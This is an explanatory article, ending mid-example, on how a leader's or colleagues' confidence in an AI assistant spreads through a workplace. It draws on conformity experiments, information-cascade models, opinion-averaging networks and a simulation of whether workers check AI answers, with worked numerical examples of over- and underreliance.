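# How Leaders' and Colleagues' Confidence in AI Spreads Through Organisations

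## What it means to trust an AI tool because others do

Suppose a company gives everyone in a department the same AI assistant, which drafts letters, summarises contracts and answers questions about company rules. At a meeting, the department head tells her staff that she has used it for a month and that it is excellent. Most of them have not opened it yet, but they have already formed an opinion of it from what she said.

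Workers ordinarily learn about an AI assistant from what the people around them say and do, because few have time to try it on several hundred tasks with known answers. The department head is a local leader, meaning the manager or respected colleague whose view of the tool a worker sees most directly. Her staff may come to rely on the assistant too much, too little, or about as much as its accuracy warrants, and watching them use it will not show which.

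### Using, trusting and relying

Adoption means starting to use a tool or using it regularly, regardless of what the user does with its output. Trust is a belief about how dependable the tool is. Reliance means acting on its output. The three often go together, but not always. A lawyer who opens an AI assistant every morning and then rewrites everything it drafts has adopted it but barely relies on it.

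The most widely accepted definition of trust in machines comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people who work with automatic systems. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. According to the review, trust influences whether people rely on a machine but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it off because switching it on takes too long. People can also trust a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automatic navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

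Calibrated reliance means relying on a tool according to its real accuracy on the task at hand. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring output that is right and would have helped. Adoption figures cannot reveal either. Suppose two workers each give the assistant the same 100 tasks, and it gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Their adoption figures are the same, whichever answers they accept.

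| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks put to the assistant | 100 | 100 |
| Answers accepted | 95 | 60 |
| Right answers accepted | 77 | 56 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 | 4 |
| Overreliance | 18 of 20 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Underreliance | 3 of 80 (about 4%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |

A and B look identical in the company's usage records, but A accepts nearly every mistake, while B catches most of them and also rejects many correct answers. Which of them does better overall depends on what B does with the 40 answers he rejects. A finishes with at most 82 correct results, even if he does his five rejected tasks perfectly himself. B has accepted 56 correct answers, so he is sure to beat A if he gets at least 27 of his 40 rejected tasks right himself.

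The number of AI answers a colleague accepts is limited evidence of how well she judges them. If a tool gets 80 out of 100 answers right and she accepts 80, she may have picked out the 80 right ones, or she may have accepted four in every five without reading them, in which case about 16 of the 80 would be wrong.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same complaint about research practice. They reviewed 22 experiments and found that many report how often people agree with an AI or switch to its answer, but that neither figure shows whether people were right to agree. High scores on a trust questionnaire don't show this either. They also point out that researchers count overreliance in different ways. The table above includes every task. Other researchers count only the tasks on which the person's own first answer differed from the AI's, reasoning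 that someone who would have made the same mistake alone was not misled. Percentages from the two methods are not comparable.

Real workplaces seldom have even the raw numbers for such a table. Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, followed a technology company with more than 300,000 employees as it introduced a search tool that writes answers to personnel questions. Of the 25 employees who answered their survey, 19 used the tool daily or weekly, and 13 said they never or rarely clicked the sources shown with its answers. The sample is tiny, and skipping the sources is not necessarily overreliance, since some people had a simple question and judged the answer good enough. Still, the survey found frequent use alongside little checking, and neither figure shows how many employees had acted on a wrong answer. One interviewee thought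 that colleagues "innately trust" whatever the company provides and that they trusted AI too much.

### Why people follow a leader

The department head may simply know more than her staff, because she has used the assistant for a month and they haven't used it at all. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) use the term informational influence for accepting what someone else says as evidence about reality. Relying on her view is often sensible, but how sensible depends on how she formed it. She spent the month drafting letters, which taught her little about how well the assistant handles contracts. If she took her opinion from other department heads, her staff may be joining an information cascade, in which people follow earlier decisions regardless of their own evidence. Ten satisfied colleagues also provide weaker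 evidence than ten independent tests would, because people who use the same model tend to meet the same errors.

A leader can also reward and punish. Deutsch and Gerard called the pull to conform to another person's expectations normative influence. It usually occurs together with informational influence, but people can go along with a view they do not hold. Deutsch and Gerard's experiment partly separated the two. They asked 101 students to match the lengths of lines, an easy task, after learning what the other participants had answered. The experimenters had arranged those answers so that 12 of every 18 were plainly wrong. Over two series of 18 judgments, students who sat face to face with the others copied a wrong answer 7.08 times on average. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button did so 5.92 times. The experimenters told a further set of students behind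 partitions that they formed a group, and that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. These students, who felt they owed something to the group, copied a wrong answer 12.47 times on average, about twice as often as the other students behind partitions, even though the prize was for accuracy.

The conformity that remained when partitions separated the students looks more like informational influence, though Deutsch and Gerard concede that some students did not realise they were anonymous.

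Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people see others doing, from injunctive norms, which are what people think others approve of or expect. They left handbills on car windscreens in a parking garage and watched what drivers did with them. When the garage was littered, 41% of drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, against 11% when it was clean, although disapproval of littering is widespread and did not depend on the state of the floor. The two kinds of norm can also conflict in an office, where the written policy requires staff to check every AI answer but everyone can see colleagues pasting drafts straight into e-mails.

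People also guess at descriptive norms they cannot see. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), students at an American liberal arts college estimated, on average, that 64.5% of their peers regularly use generative AI for schoolwork. Groups that used it more gave higher estimates, but the data cannot show whether the belief led to the use or the reverse. A boss is a stronger source of norms in one respect. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) note in *Would I regret being different?* that a boss can convey both kinds of norm at once and can penalise people who ignore them.

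Normative influence can discourage people from using an AI tool. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort blurred images into 16 categories. Each worker made a first choice, then saw the suggestion of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. A personnel specialist scored the workers afterwards, and a good score improved their chance of a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched. Workers whose switching was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others, and they were less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%). Everyone had heard the same figure for the AI's accuracy, so a lower opinion of the tool probably does not explain the difference. The workers seem to have feared looking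 unsure of their own judgment.

In Almog's model, κ is the AI's chance of being right. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own is below κ. If she expects the evaluator to mark her down for relying on the AI, her cutoff drops to κ − λ, where λ is the penalty expressed in points of accuracy. With κ at 85% and a penalty worth ten points, a worker who is 80% sure of her answer keeps it, though the AI is more likely to be right. A reward for relying on the AI makes λ negative. If the reward is also worth ten points, the cutoff rises to 95%, and a worker who is 90% sure gives up her answer for one that is less likely to be right. A department head who likes to see people using the assistant and one who thinks using it is lazy can therefore both reduce accuracy without changing anyone's mind about how good the assistant is.

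A worker who follows a leader's advice may also expect the leader to take the blame for a bad result. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) uses a model to show that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know themselves. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011), a set of lecture slides, describes the motive as "share the blame". Scharfstein and Stein's model assumes that able managers tend to receive the same information, so a manager who makes the same mistake as others is more likely to be thought able than one who makes a mistake alone.

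Workers who count on this kind of cover may be mistaken. At the company that Ali and colleagues studied, a member of the project team reported telling users that "the risk is on you". Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 302 people to imagine that they had processed bank loans with a partner and that the pair had turned out to discriminate. People took 47.81 out of 100 points of responsibility when the partner was an AI and 40.81 when it was human. Three further studies found gaps of 9 to 14 points, including when participants judged someone else. These studies used imagined cases and compared AI partners with human ones, so they don't show how much protection a boss's recommendation gives.

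### From the leader's view to the worker's errors

For the head's remark to change the quality of the department's work, several things have to happen in turn:

1. The leader forms a view of the tool.
2. Workers see or hear that view.
3. Their trust in the tool changes.
4. They do more or less verification, which means checking an AI answer against a source, a test or another person before using it.
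5. Errors rise or fall.

Lee and See (2004) cite research showing that reputation and gossip shape people's trust in someone they have never dealt with, but they note that hardly anyone had tested this idea on machines. In *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?*, Pitts and Motamedi (2026) surveyed 229 students and found that those who felt more encouragement from peers and teachers also tended to trust chatbots more. Encouragement was linked to students' intention to use chatbots only indirectly, through what they thought of the chatbots. Because the survey was conducted at a single point in time, it cannot rule out that students who already trusted chatbots sought out like-minded friends.

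Studies disagree on how closely reliance on AI follows trust. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites some work in which trust is a main reason people hand tasks to an AI, and other work in which reported trust does not match actual reliance. The clearest figures come from an experiment with 20 doctors in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026). For each of 30 cases, the doctor made a diagnosis, saw the diagnosis of a simulated assistant that was right about 71% of the time, made a final decision, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the assistant. In cases where they had first disagreed with the assistant, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Because these rates cover only initial disagreements,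 they are not comparable with the percentages for Workers A and B.

The doctors' trust came from watching the assistant succeed and fail. Nobody had praised it to them, and trust based on a department head's recommendation might have different effects. The more trusting doctors may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to trust. A follow-up with laypeople answering science questions gives some reason to think that people with high trust over-rely on AI partly because they take less care. Overreliance fell when the software made participants whose trust was above 8 out of 10 wait ten seconds before their final decision.

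The experiments by Almog and by Srinivasan and Thomason probably make people look more independent than they are at work, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. In the face-to-face version of Deutsch and Gerard's study, students who wrote down their own judgment first copied the wrong answers an average of 1.67 times, compared with 7.08 for those who didn't. People who ask an assistant for a draft usually have no answer of their own yet.

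Worker B rejected 24 right answers, so hearing the head praise the assistant might also improve his work. Suppose it persuades him to accept 20 more of the 40 answers he had turned down. If he reads them properly and picks 20 right ones, his overreliance stays at 4 of 20 and his underreliance drops from 24 of 80 to 4. If he picks 20 at random, about 8 of them will be wrong, and his overreliance triples to about 12 of 20. In both cases he hears the same remark and accepts 80 answers in total. The head would help him more by telling him what she had found the assistant good and bad at, because general praise leaves him to find the bad answers himself. Lee and See use the term "functionally specific" for trust in particular functions of a system.

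## When the leader speaks first: the information cascade model

Staff who know only that their leader approves of an AI assistant must weigh her approval against what they have seen of it themselves. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently modelled how rational people make this kind of decision. Both papers found that everyone can make the same wrong choice, even when their combined evidence is more than enough to identify the right one.

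### How a cascade starts

In the simplest version of the model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that has an even chance of being worth adopting. Each person has a private signal, which is evidence that nobody else sees, such as the result of trying a tool on a few tasks. The signal is correct with probability p, which is more than half. Everyone can see what earlier people chose but not their signals.

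People combine the evidence by Bayes' rule. The odds that adoption is worthwhile start at 1 to 1. If each signal has probability p of being right, each independent favourable signal multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), and each unfavourable one divides them by the same amount. When p is 70%, the multiplier is 7/3.

The first person has only her own signal, so others can infer it from her choice. Suppose she adopts. If the second person's signal is also favourable, he adopts too. If it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose he also adopts. The third person now knows that the first signal was favourable and that the second probably was. Together they outweigh one unfavourable signal, so she adopts whatever her own signal is, and the fourth person learns nothing new from her choice. He has the same public evidence she had, so he and everyone after him also adopt,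 in what is called an information cascade. If the first two people had made different choices, their signals would have cancelled and the third person would have relied only on her own.

Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. After ten people, the chance that none has begun is below 0.1%. If each person's signal is right with probability p, the chance that a long line of people ends up in the correct cascade is p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. When p is 70%, this comes to about 75%, so a thousand people, each with separate evidence, do only slightly better than one of them would alone.

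Banerjee illustrates the waste with 100 diners choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Before anyone arrives, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine diners have private signals that B is better, but the one whose signal favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second diner's signal cancels out the first diner's, so she relies on the initial odds and also chooses A. The third diner learns nothing from her choice, which leaves him in the same position, and all 100 eat at A. If the second diner had followed her own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after him.

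### A leader and nine workers

Suppose a leader and nine workers each test a new AI tool that has an even chance of suiting the team's work. The leader's test is right 80% of the time, and each worker's test is right 70% of the time. The leader announces her result first. If it is favourable, the odds that the tool suits the work rise to 4 to 1 before a worker considers his own result.

| Leader's verdict | Worker's own test | Odds that the tool suits | Chance that it suits |
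|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Favourable | 4 × 7/3 = 28/3 | 90% |
| Favourable | Unfavourable | 4 × 3/7 = 12/7 | 63% |
| Unfavourable | Favourable | 1/4 × 7/3 = 7/12 | 37% |
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 1/4 × 3/7 = 3/28 | 10% |

The first worker follows the leader's verdict on the tool, whatever his own test showed. The second worker realises this, so she learns nothing from his choice and follows the leader too. All nine workers end up following the leader, so the team is wrong whenever the leader is, which is 20% of the time. If the leader had kept quiet and the nine had voted separately and in secret, the majority would have been wrong about 10% of the time.

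The team's mistakes are split evenly between cases where everyone adopts an unsuitable tool and cases where everyone rejects a suitable one. The model therefore gives no reason to expect deference to cause overreliance more often than underreliance. If a sceptical leader's test wrongly indicates that a suitable tool is unsuitable, deference leads the team to underrely on it.

Staff will follow a leader who is only slightly better informed than they are. If her test were right 71% of the time, everyone would still follow her, and the team would be wrong 29% of the time, compared with about 25% for nine workers speaking in turn with no leader. Bikhchandani and colleagues call someone whom others follow in this way a fashion leader. They prove that everyone from the third person on is better off if the first person's information is slightly worse than theirs rather than slightly better, because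 the second person then uses his own information.

A leader with an undeserved reputation does more damage. Suppose the team believes her test is right 80% of the time, but the true figure is 60%, perhaps because she built her reputation judging how well tools draft letters and this one reviews contracts. The workers make the same calculation as before, so they all follow her, and the team is wrong 40% of the time. A worker whose own test contradicts hers thinks the leader has a 63% chance of being right, when the real chance is 39%.

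If the workers knew her true record, those whose tests contradicted her would go by their own results, and later workers could learn from them. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the cascade model to groups in which everyone sees the same AI prediction, and its formulas also fit a leader's public verdict. They give an error rate of about 22% for this better-informed team. The workers' mistaken belief about the leader therefore accounts for about 18 of the 40 percentage points of error.

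### Why it makes sense to follow

Workers who follow the 80% leader are acting sensibly, because each is right 80% of the time by deferring and would be right only 70% of the time alone. But colleagues further down the line lose out, because they never find out what those workers' own tests showed. Banerjee calls this harm to others a "herd externality". Workers who follow advice to trust their own judgment more would each accept a lower chance of being right so that others could learn from them.

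Deference can also be the better policy for the whole group. Three workers voting separately would be wrong about 22% of the time, slightly more often than the leader, while five would be wrong about 16% of the time. Even the nine-person vote is less accurate than a leader who is right more than about 90% of the time.

Testing also takes time, and a worker who will follow the leader regardless of the result has no reason to test. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect that when people must pay for information, they will gather it only until a cascade starts. For an AI tool, the leader's endorsement would then end the team's testing, and if she was wrong, nobody would have the evidence to correct her.

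People who overrate their own judgment can therefore be useful to a group. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of three decades of this research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) describe how an overconfident person acts on her own signal where others would follow those before them, and so reveals it to everyone after her. If the workers in the team wrongly thought their leader, who is right 80% of the time, was a little less reliable than themselves, the formulas of Lu and colleagues imply that they would settle on the wrong verdict about 17% of the time instead of 20%. The advantage disappears once the leader is right about 85% of the time.

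### When everyone tests the same model

The nine-person vote does well only because the nine tests are independent. Suppose instead that all nine workers run the same model on the same set of the vendor's demonstration tasks. They see much the same output and draw the same conclusion, so they have one signal rather than nine. The majority is then wrong 30% of the time, more often than the leader alone. A secret ballot would not help, because the workers are not copying one another.

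The nine reports would also look far more convincing than they are. A manager who treated them as independent evidence would raise 7/3 to the ninth power and put the odds at about 2,050 to 1, when the true odds are 7 to 3. Workers who try the tool on their own tasks share only the faults the model shows across all their work, so their error rate should normally fall between 10% and 30%.

Lu and colleagues analyse this mistake on social media, where a platform may attach an AI's verdict on whether a news story is true. Each user sees the verdict, forms her own impression, looks at earlier users' judgments and then records her own. If the AI is at least as accurate as a typical user, the first user should follow its verdict regardless of her own impression, and so should everyone after her. The record may then show thousands of people in agreement, but the only evidence in it is the AI's one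 verdict. An observer who treats each judgment as independent grows more confident with every new one.

Making the AI more accurate helps less than one might expect. Once people defer to it from the start, they accept all its verdicts, including the wrong ones. With a weaker AI, users still rely partly on their own impressions, which sometimes lead the group to correct a wrong verdict and sometimes to reject a right one. Lu and colleagues suggest giving different users verdicts from different models. In their simulations, this kept groups better informed whether the AI was strong or weak.

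### What people do in experiments

The model assumes that people weigh evidence perfectly. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested how closely real people match this assumption. The experimenters used one of two urns without revealing which. Participants each saw a private draw from the urn, then took turns publicly guessing which one it was, earning money for a correct guess. When the first guesses agreed, later participants had good reason to follow them even if their own draw suggested the other urn. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early evidence justified one.

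Later experiments showed that people follow others less readily than they should. *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012) pooled 13 experiments, with 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants, and estimated for each decision the chance that going against one's own signal would be correct. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would go against their signal whenever that chance was above 50%. On average, participants went against theirs half the time only when the chance reached 61%. They went against their signal in 60% of the situations where they should have, and stuck with it in 92% of the situations where that was the right choice.

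These mistakes cost the participants little, because many were close decisions. Even when they should have abandoned their own signal, they earned 87% of what the best choices would have brought. An earlier analysis by Weizsäcker (2010) found worse choices, with a crossing point of 68% and only 44% of people following others when they should. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues attribute much of the difference to Weizsäcker's estimating the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the participants had known the true figures.

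A worker whose own test contradicts the 80% leader has a 63% chance of being right if he follows her. This is barely above the 61% at which laboratory participants split evenly between following and dissenting. If workers behaved like those participants, only slightly more than half would follow the leader, and by Weizsäcker's figure fewer than half would. Each open dissent would then reveal an unfavourable test. After one such dissent, the next worker with an unfavourable test faces odds of 4 × 3/7 × 3/7, or 36 to 49, that the tool suits. That is a 42% chance, so she should dissent too. The uniform obedience in the worked example is therefore an extreme case.

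People can also give an AI's verdict too little weight and still be misled by it. Lu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with 480 sequences in which 11 participants, one after another, judged whether a news item was true. The AI was right 75% of the time, and the participants' own first impressions were right about 51.5% of the time. People who knew these figures should always have followed the AI. When participants recorded an impression before seeing the AI's verdict, they gave the verdict only about half the weight of that impression on average, though a minority gave it more weight than their own view. Even so, when the AI was wrong, the groups that had seen its verdict reached the correct answer well under half the time, compared with roughly 54% for groups without an AI.

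The AI's verdict also carried more weight when participants saw it before forming their own first impression. It then counted for as much as about 6 earlier participants' judgments, compared with about 3.5 when it came afterwards.

Deference is probably stronger in offices than in these laboratories. In the urn experiments, participants knew how accurate everyone's signal was, and nobody was trying to please a superior. Workers have to guess how good their leader's judgment is, and they may also want to please the leader. In Deutsch and Gerard's line-matching experiment, students followed others far more when they felt they owed the group something.

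### Letting juniors speak first

A cascade behind a leader should be easy to break because it rests on a single test, however many people have joined it. One published test of the tool has the same effect as one open dissent, even if it is no more reliable than a worker's own test. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity that depends on punishing deviants, which tends to grow stronger as more people join. If a team keeps using a tool after someone has circulated clear evidence against it, its members may be following the leader for reasons that have little to do with information.

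As a possible example of a cascade that broke, they cite 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village, some of whom began planting a hybrid seed that yielded three times as much as the old one. The share planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers decided the hybrid tasted worse.

Occasional public tests can make a correct cascade much more likely. In a version of the model where private signals are right 75% of the time, the group has an 81% chance of being in the correct cascade by the thousandth person if there are no public signals. That chance rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98% with ten.

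Another remedy is to let the best-informed person speak last. Bikhchandani and colleagues think this would help the group but doubt that it would happen on its own, because the best-informed person loses least by going first. Some courts have made it a rule. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority. Bikhchandani and colleagues report in their 2021 survey that some courts today, including those of the US Navy, use a similar order.

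Reversing the order would help the team of ten, but less than one might hope, because the workers can start a cascade of their own. Suppose the nine workers speak in turn, and each goes by his own test when the evidence so far is evenly balanced. As soon as one verdict leads by two, the remaining workers follow it. The leader should follow it too, even if her own test disagrees, because two workers' tests against hers leave odds of 49 to 36, or a 58% chance, that they are right. The team is then wrong about 16% of the time, compared with 20% when she speaks first.

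The team does much better if the workers write down their verdicts before anyone speaks. The leader then adds her own. If the workers have split five to four, her verdict decides the matter; otherwise, the team follows the workers' majority. This procedure gives a wrong verdict only about 7% of the time. Banerjee similarly concludes that a large group can gain by preventing the first few people from seeing one another's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that patients who want a second medical opinion consider not telling the second doctor what the first one thought.

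People don't need to hide their choices if they share their evidence. In the model, a group whose members can see one another's evidence as well as their choices eventually settles on the right answer. Cascades also depend on choices being coarse. If each person's behaviour shifted slightly with every change in the evidence, others could infer the evidence from the behaviour and keep learning. Workers rely on an AI assistant to varying degrees, but their colleagues usually see only whether they have it open. Each person in the model also decides only once, whereas colleagues who work together can keep averaging their beliefs with one another's for months.

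## A simulation of colleagues learning whether to check AI answers

Biswas (2026) simulates workers who repeatedly decide whether to check an AI assistant's answers. For each task, the simulated workers either solve it alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify the answer. They learn about the AI from their own experience and from colleagues. Biswas did not fit the model to data on real people, so its numbers are mainly useful for comparing one kind of influence with another.

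### Solving, accepting or checking

Agents tend to choose the option with the highest utility, meaning its expected benefit minus its cost. The simplified version below illustrates this choice with formulas and numbers that are not taken from Biswas. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The agent's chance of solving the task alone is *a*, and the cost of checking is *c*. Her trust, *q*, is how likely she thinks the AI is to be right.

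| Option | Utility | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Solve alone | a | She relies on her own ability |
| Accept unchecked | q | She relies on the AI |
| Verify | q + (1 − q)a − c | She keeps a right answer, replaces a wrong one with her own attempt, and pays for the check |

If a is 0.6 and c is 0.12, the agent does best to solve the task alone when her trust is below 0.3, verify the AI's answer when her trust is between 0.3 and 0.8, and accept the answer unchecked when her trust is above 0.8. The upper cutoff is 1 − c/a, so she accepts unchecked answers at lower levels of trust when checking takes more effort or when she doubts she could do better herself.

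Misplaced trust lowers an agent's earnings. If the AI is right 60% of the time but the agent believes it is right 90% of the time, she accepts every answer and earns 0.60 per task on average. Checking would have earned her 0.72. Biswas calls this difference of 0.12 per task calibration regret, the loss that comes from relying on an AI in a way that does not match its quality.

After each task, the agents update their trust in the AI by Bayes' rule, much like keeping a running tally of its right and wrong answers. An agent who starts as if she had seen six right answers and four wrong ones has a trust of 0.60. If she checks ten more answers and finds five right, her tally is 11 out of 20 and her trust falls to 0.55. If she accepts ten answers unchecked, she never learns which were right, so her tally and her trust stay the same. An agent who overrates the AI tends to stop checking its answers,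 so she stops collecting the evidence that would correct her.

This asymmetry had only a modest effect on trust in Biswas's simulation. When the AI was poor, agents who observed its performance through checking ended with an average trust of 0.497, compared with 0.534 for agents who did not. A good AI raised average trust from 0.375 to 0.871. Task difficulty and AI quality affected overreliance more than anything else Biswas varied. Agents usually deferred to the AI when they disagreed with it, so they often gave up correct answers.

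### Averaging opinions with a leader

Colleagues also tell one another what they think of the tool. A common model of this is DeGroot averaging, in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. Jackson and Golub (2020), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, write the rule as p(t) = Tp(t − 1), where p(t) is the list of everyone's beliefs at time t and T is a table of the weights each person gives to everyone's beliefs, including their own. Each person's weights add up to 1.

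Suppose a leader puts a weight of 0.8 on her own view of the assistant and 0.1 on the view of each of her two staff, Ana and Ben. Ana and Ben each put half their weight on their own view and half on the leader's. The leader's trust in the assistant starts at 0.95, Ana's at 0.60 and Ben's at 0.70.

| | Leader | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.950 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| After one round | 0.890 | 0.775 | 0.825 | 0.830 |
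| After two rounds | 0.872 | 0.833 | 0.858 | 0.854 |
| In the long run | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.864 |

The team has learned nothing new about the assistant, but its average trust has risen from 0.75 to 0.864 because the leader's opening view influences the outcome far more than her staff's views do. In the long run, a person's influence is the sum of the influence of everyone who listens to her, each multiplied by the weight they give her. If L, A and B are the influence of the leader, Ana and Ben, then A = 0.1L + 0.5A, so A = 0.2L, and the same holds for B. The three must add up to 1, so 1.4L = 1 and L = 5/7. Ana and Ben have 1/7 each, and the final trust is 5/7 × 0.95 + 1/7 × 0.60 + 1/7 × 0.70 = 0.864.

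More staff would not dilute the leader's influence if she still gave them 0.2 of her weight in total. With 200 staff, each splitting their weight evenly between themselves and her, her share of the influence would remain 5/7 and the staff would divide the other 2/7. Jackson and Golub prove that, if people start with independent opinions that are right on average, a growing group's shared opinion converges on the truth only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. The leader would have less influence if she listened more. If she gave half her weight to her staff, her share would fall to 1/2.

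Averaging leaves a team's mean trust unchanged when everyone receives the same total weight. But in this team, the leader receives 1.8 (0.8 from herself and 0.5 from each of the others), while Ana and Ben receive 0.6 each. Biswas proves a mean-preservation theorem for peer learning that applies when the agents' signals are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them among the agents would not change their joint probability. Influential agents are then no more likely than others to start out enthusiastic.

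The three-person team shows why exchangeability matters. The team would settle on 0.664 if the person with a trust of 0.60 were the leader, and on 0.721 if the person with 0.70 were. The average of the three possible outcomes is 0.75, the same as the team's average trust at the start. A hierarchy therefore moves each team's trust towards its leader's, but it raises trust across a whole organisation only if leaders tend to trust the tool more than their staff do, as they might, for instance, if they chose it themselves.

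The choice of leader can also determine whether anyone checks. With the cutoff of 0.8 from the earlier example, only the leader starts out accepting answers unchecked. Once trust settles at 0.864, all three do. If the person with 0.60 had been in charge, all three would have ended up checking. They would also all check if they had equal influence and settled on 0.75. Average trust can therefore stay the same while reliance changes, because reliance depends on how many people end up on each side of the cutoff.

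### What influential agents changed in the simulation

In Biswas's runs, peer learning alone brought agents' trust closer together but left overreliance near 0.30. Biswas then added hubs, agents with many more connections than the rest. When agents learned mainly from experience, even hubs with extremely high trust had little effect, because experience kept moving agents' trust back towards what the AI could actually do. With these hubs, average trust was 0.516 and overreliance was 0.313, compared with 0.513 and 0.303 without them.

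Hubs had more influence when agents passed on opinions and had little experience to set against them. When hubs' views were unrelated to their position, trust settled at 0.530 and overreliance at 0.299. Trusting hubs raised trust to 0.549 but barely changed overreliance. Careful hubs lowered trust to 0.455 and overreliance to 0.272. In Biswas's comparison, agents already relied heavily on the AI, so many of those persuaded by a trusting hub were already accepting answers unchecked. A careful hub could move agents back across the cutoff, so that they started checking. In an initially sceptical workforce, trusting hubs might well have the larger effect.

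A hub is an agent with many connections but no formal rank or power to reward or punish anyone, so these results leave out the normative influence that Deutsch and Gerard measured and the career worries in Almog's experiment. The network is also fixed, whereas real workers can seek out colleagues who already agree with them and leaders can choose whom to hire.

Experience may also protect people less than Biswas assumes. *How trust networks shape students' opinions* (2025) simulates students who judge an AI assistant while peers press them to agree with their allies and disagree with their opponents. Trying the assistant helped them only a little, because peer pressure distorted what they learned from it. In one run, five students used the assistant, five avoided it, and all ten were opponents. Everyone's learning had settled by step 126, but only two users and no avoiders had judged the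 assistant's ability correctly. The two simulations' results differ because they weight experience differently against peer pressure, and neither can establish which weighting is realistic.

### Whether people really average opinions

Laboratory studies give DeGroot averaging mixed support. *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) reports experiments with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 students in Mexico. An estimated 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students reasoned by Bayes' rule rather than by simple averaging. This suggests that averaging is common, but that its frequency depends a good deal on who is taking part.

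Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, found that neither method described their participants well. They put people in networks of 18 and gave each person a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Participants then repeatedly guessed which of two states was true, seeing their neighbours' earlier guesses each time. They stuck to their own first guess too often and copied a central, better-informed participant too little. The DeGroot model did not fit even when its weights were changed, for example to let people favour their own view.

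Part of the problem was that people at the centre clung to their own signals, so the others seem to have had little faith in their guesses. In one network, nine participants were all connected to one another, and the other nine could see only one member of that group. The experimenters gave this central participant no private signal and told everyone so. This eliminated more than 70% of the mistakes that central participants had made when their own signal put them in the minority. The others also copied the central participant more. Similarly, a department head might be a better guide if she has not yet formed an opinion of the assistant and her staff know that she is only collecting their test results.

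Concentrated influence may or may not hurt accuracy, depending on what people believe at the start. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports an experiment, conducted with Devon Brackbill, in which people estimated quantities such as the number of gumballs in a jar. Exchanging estimates could make groups more accurate when everyone had the same number of connections. When a few members dominated, the group's accuracy depended on how accurate those members were.

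Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that concentrated influence sometimes helps. It helps mainly when a few people make extremely high estimates, which raise an ordinary average but seldom come from the person at the centre. There is less room for this benefit when people estimate an AI's accuracy, because their estimates can't exceed 100%.

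### When colleagues can see unchecked use

Overreliance increased most when Biswas added social proof, the pull to do something because one sees others doing it. In the simulation, seeing colleagues use AI answers without checking them made unchecked use more attractive. As Biswas raised the strength of this pull from 0 to 0.6, the share of tasks on which agents verified the answer fell from 0.29 to 0.002. Overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52, even though the AI was no worse than before. That increase is about eight times the reduction from careful hubs, although the comparison depends on the strengths Biswas chose for each.

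The three-person team illustrates the loop. Let m be the share of the team that accepts answers unchecked, and s the strength of social proof. Accepting an answer unchecked is now worth q + s × m, so the cutoff for checking falls from 1 − c/a to 1 − (c + s × m)/a. Suppose s is 0.3 and the three people keep their original trust of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.70.

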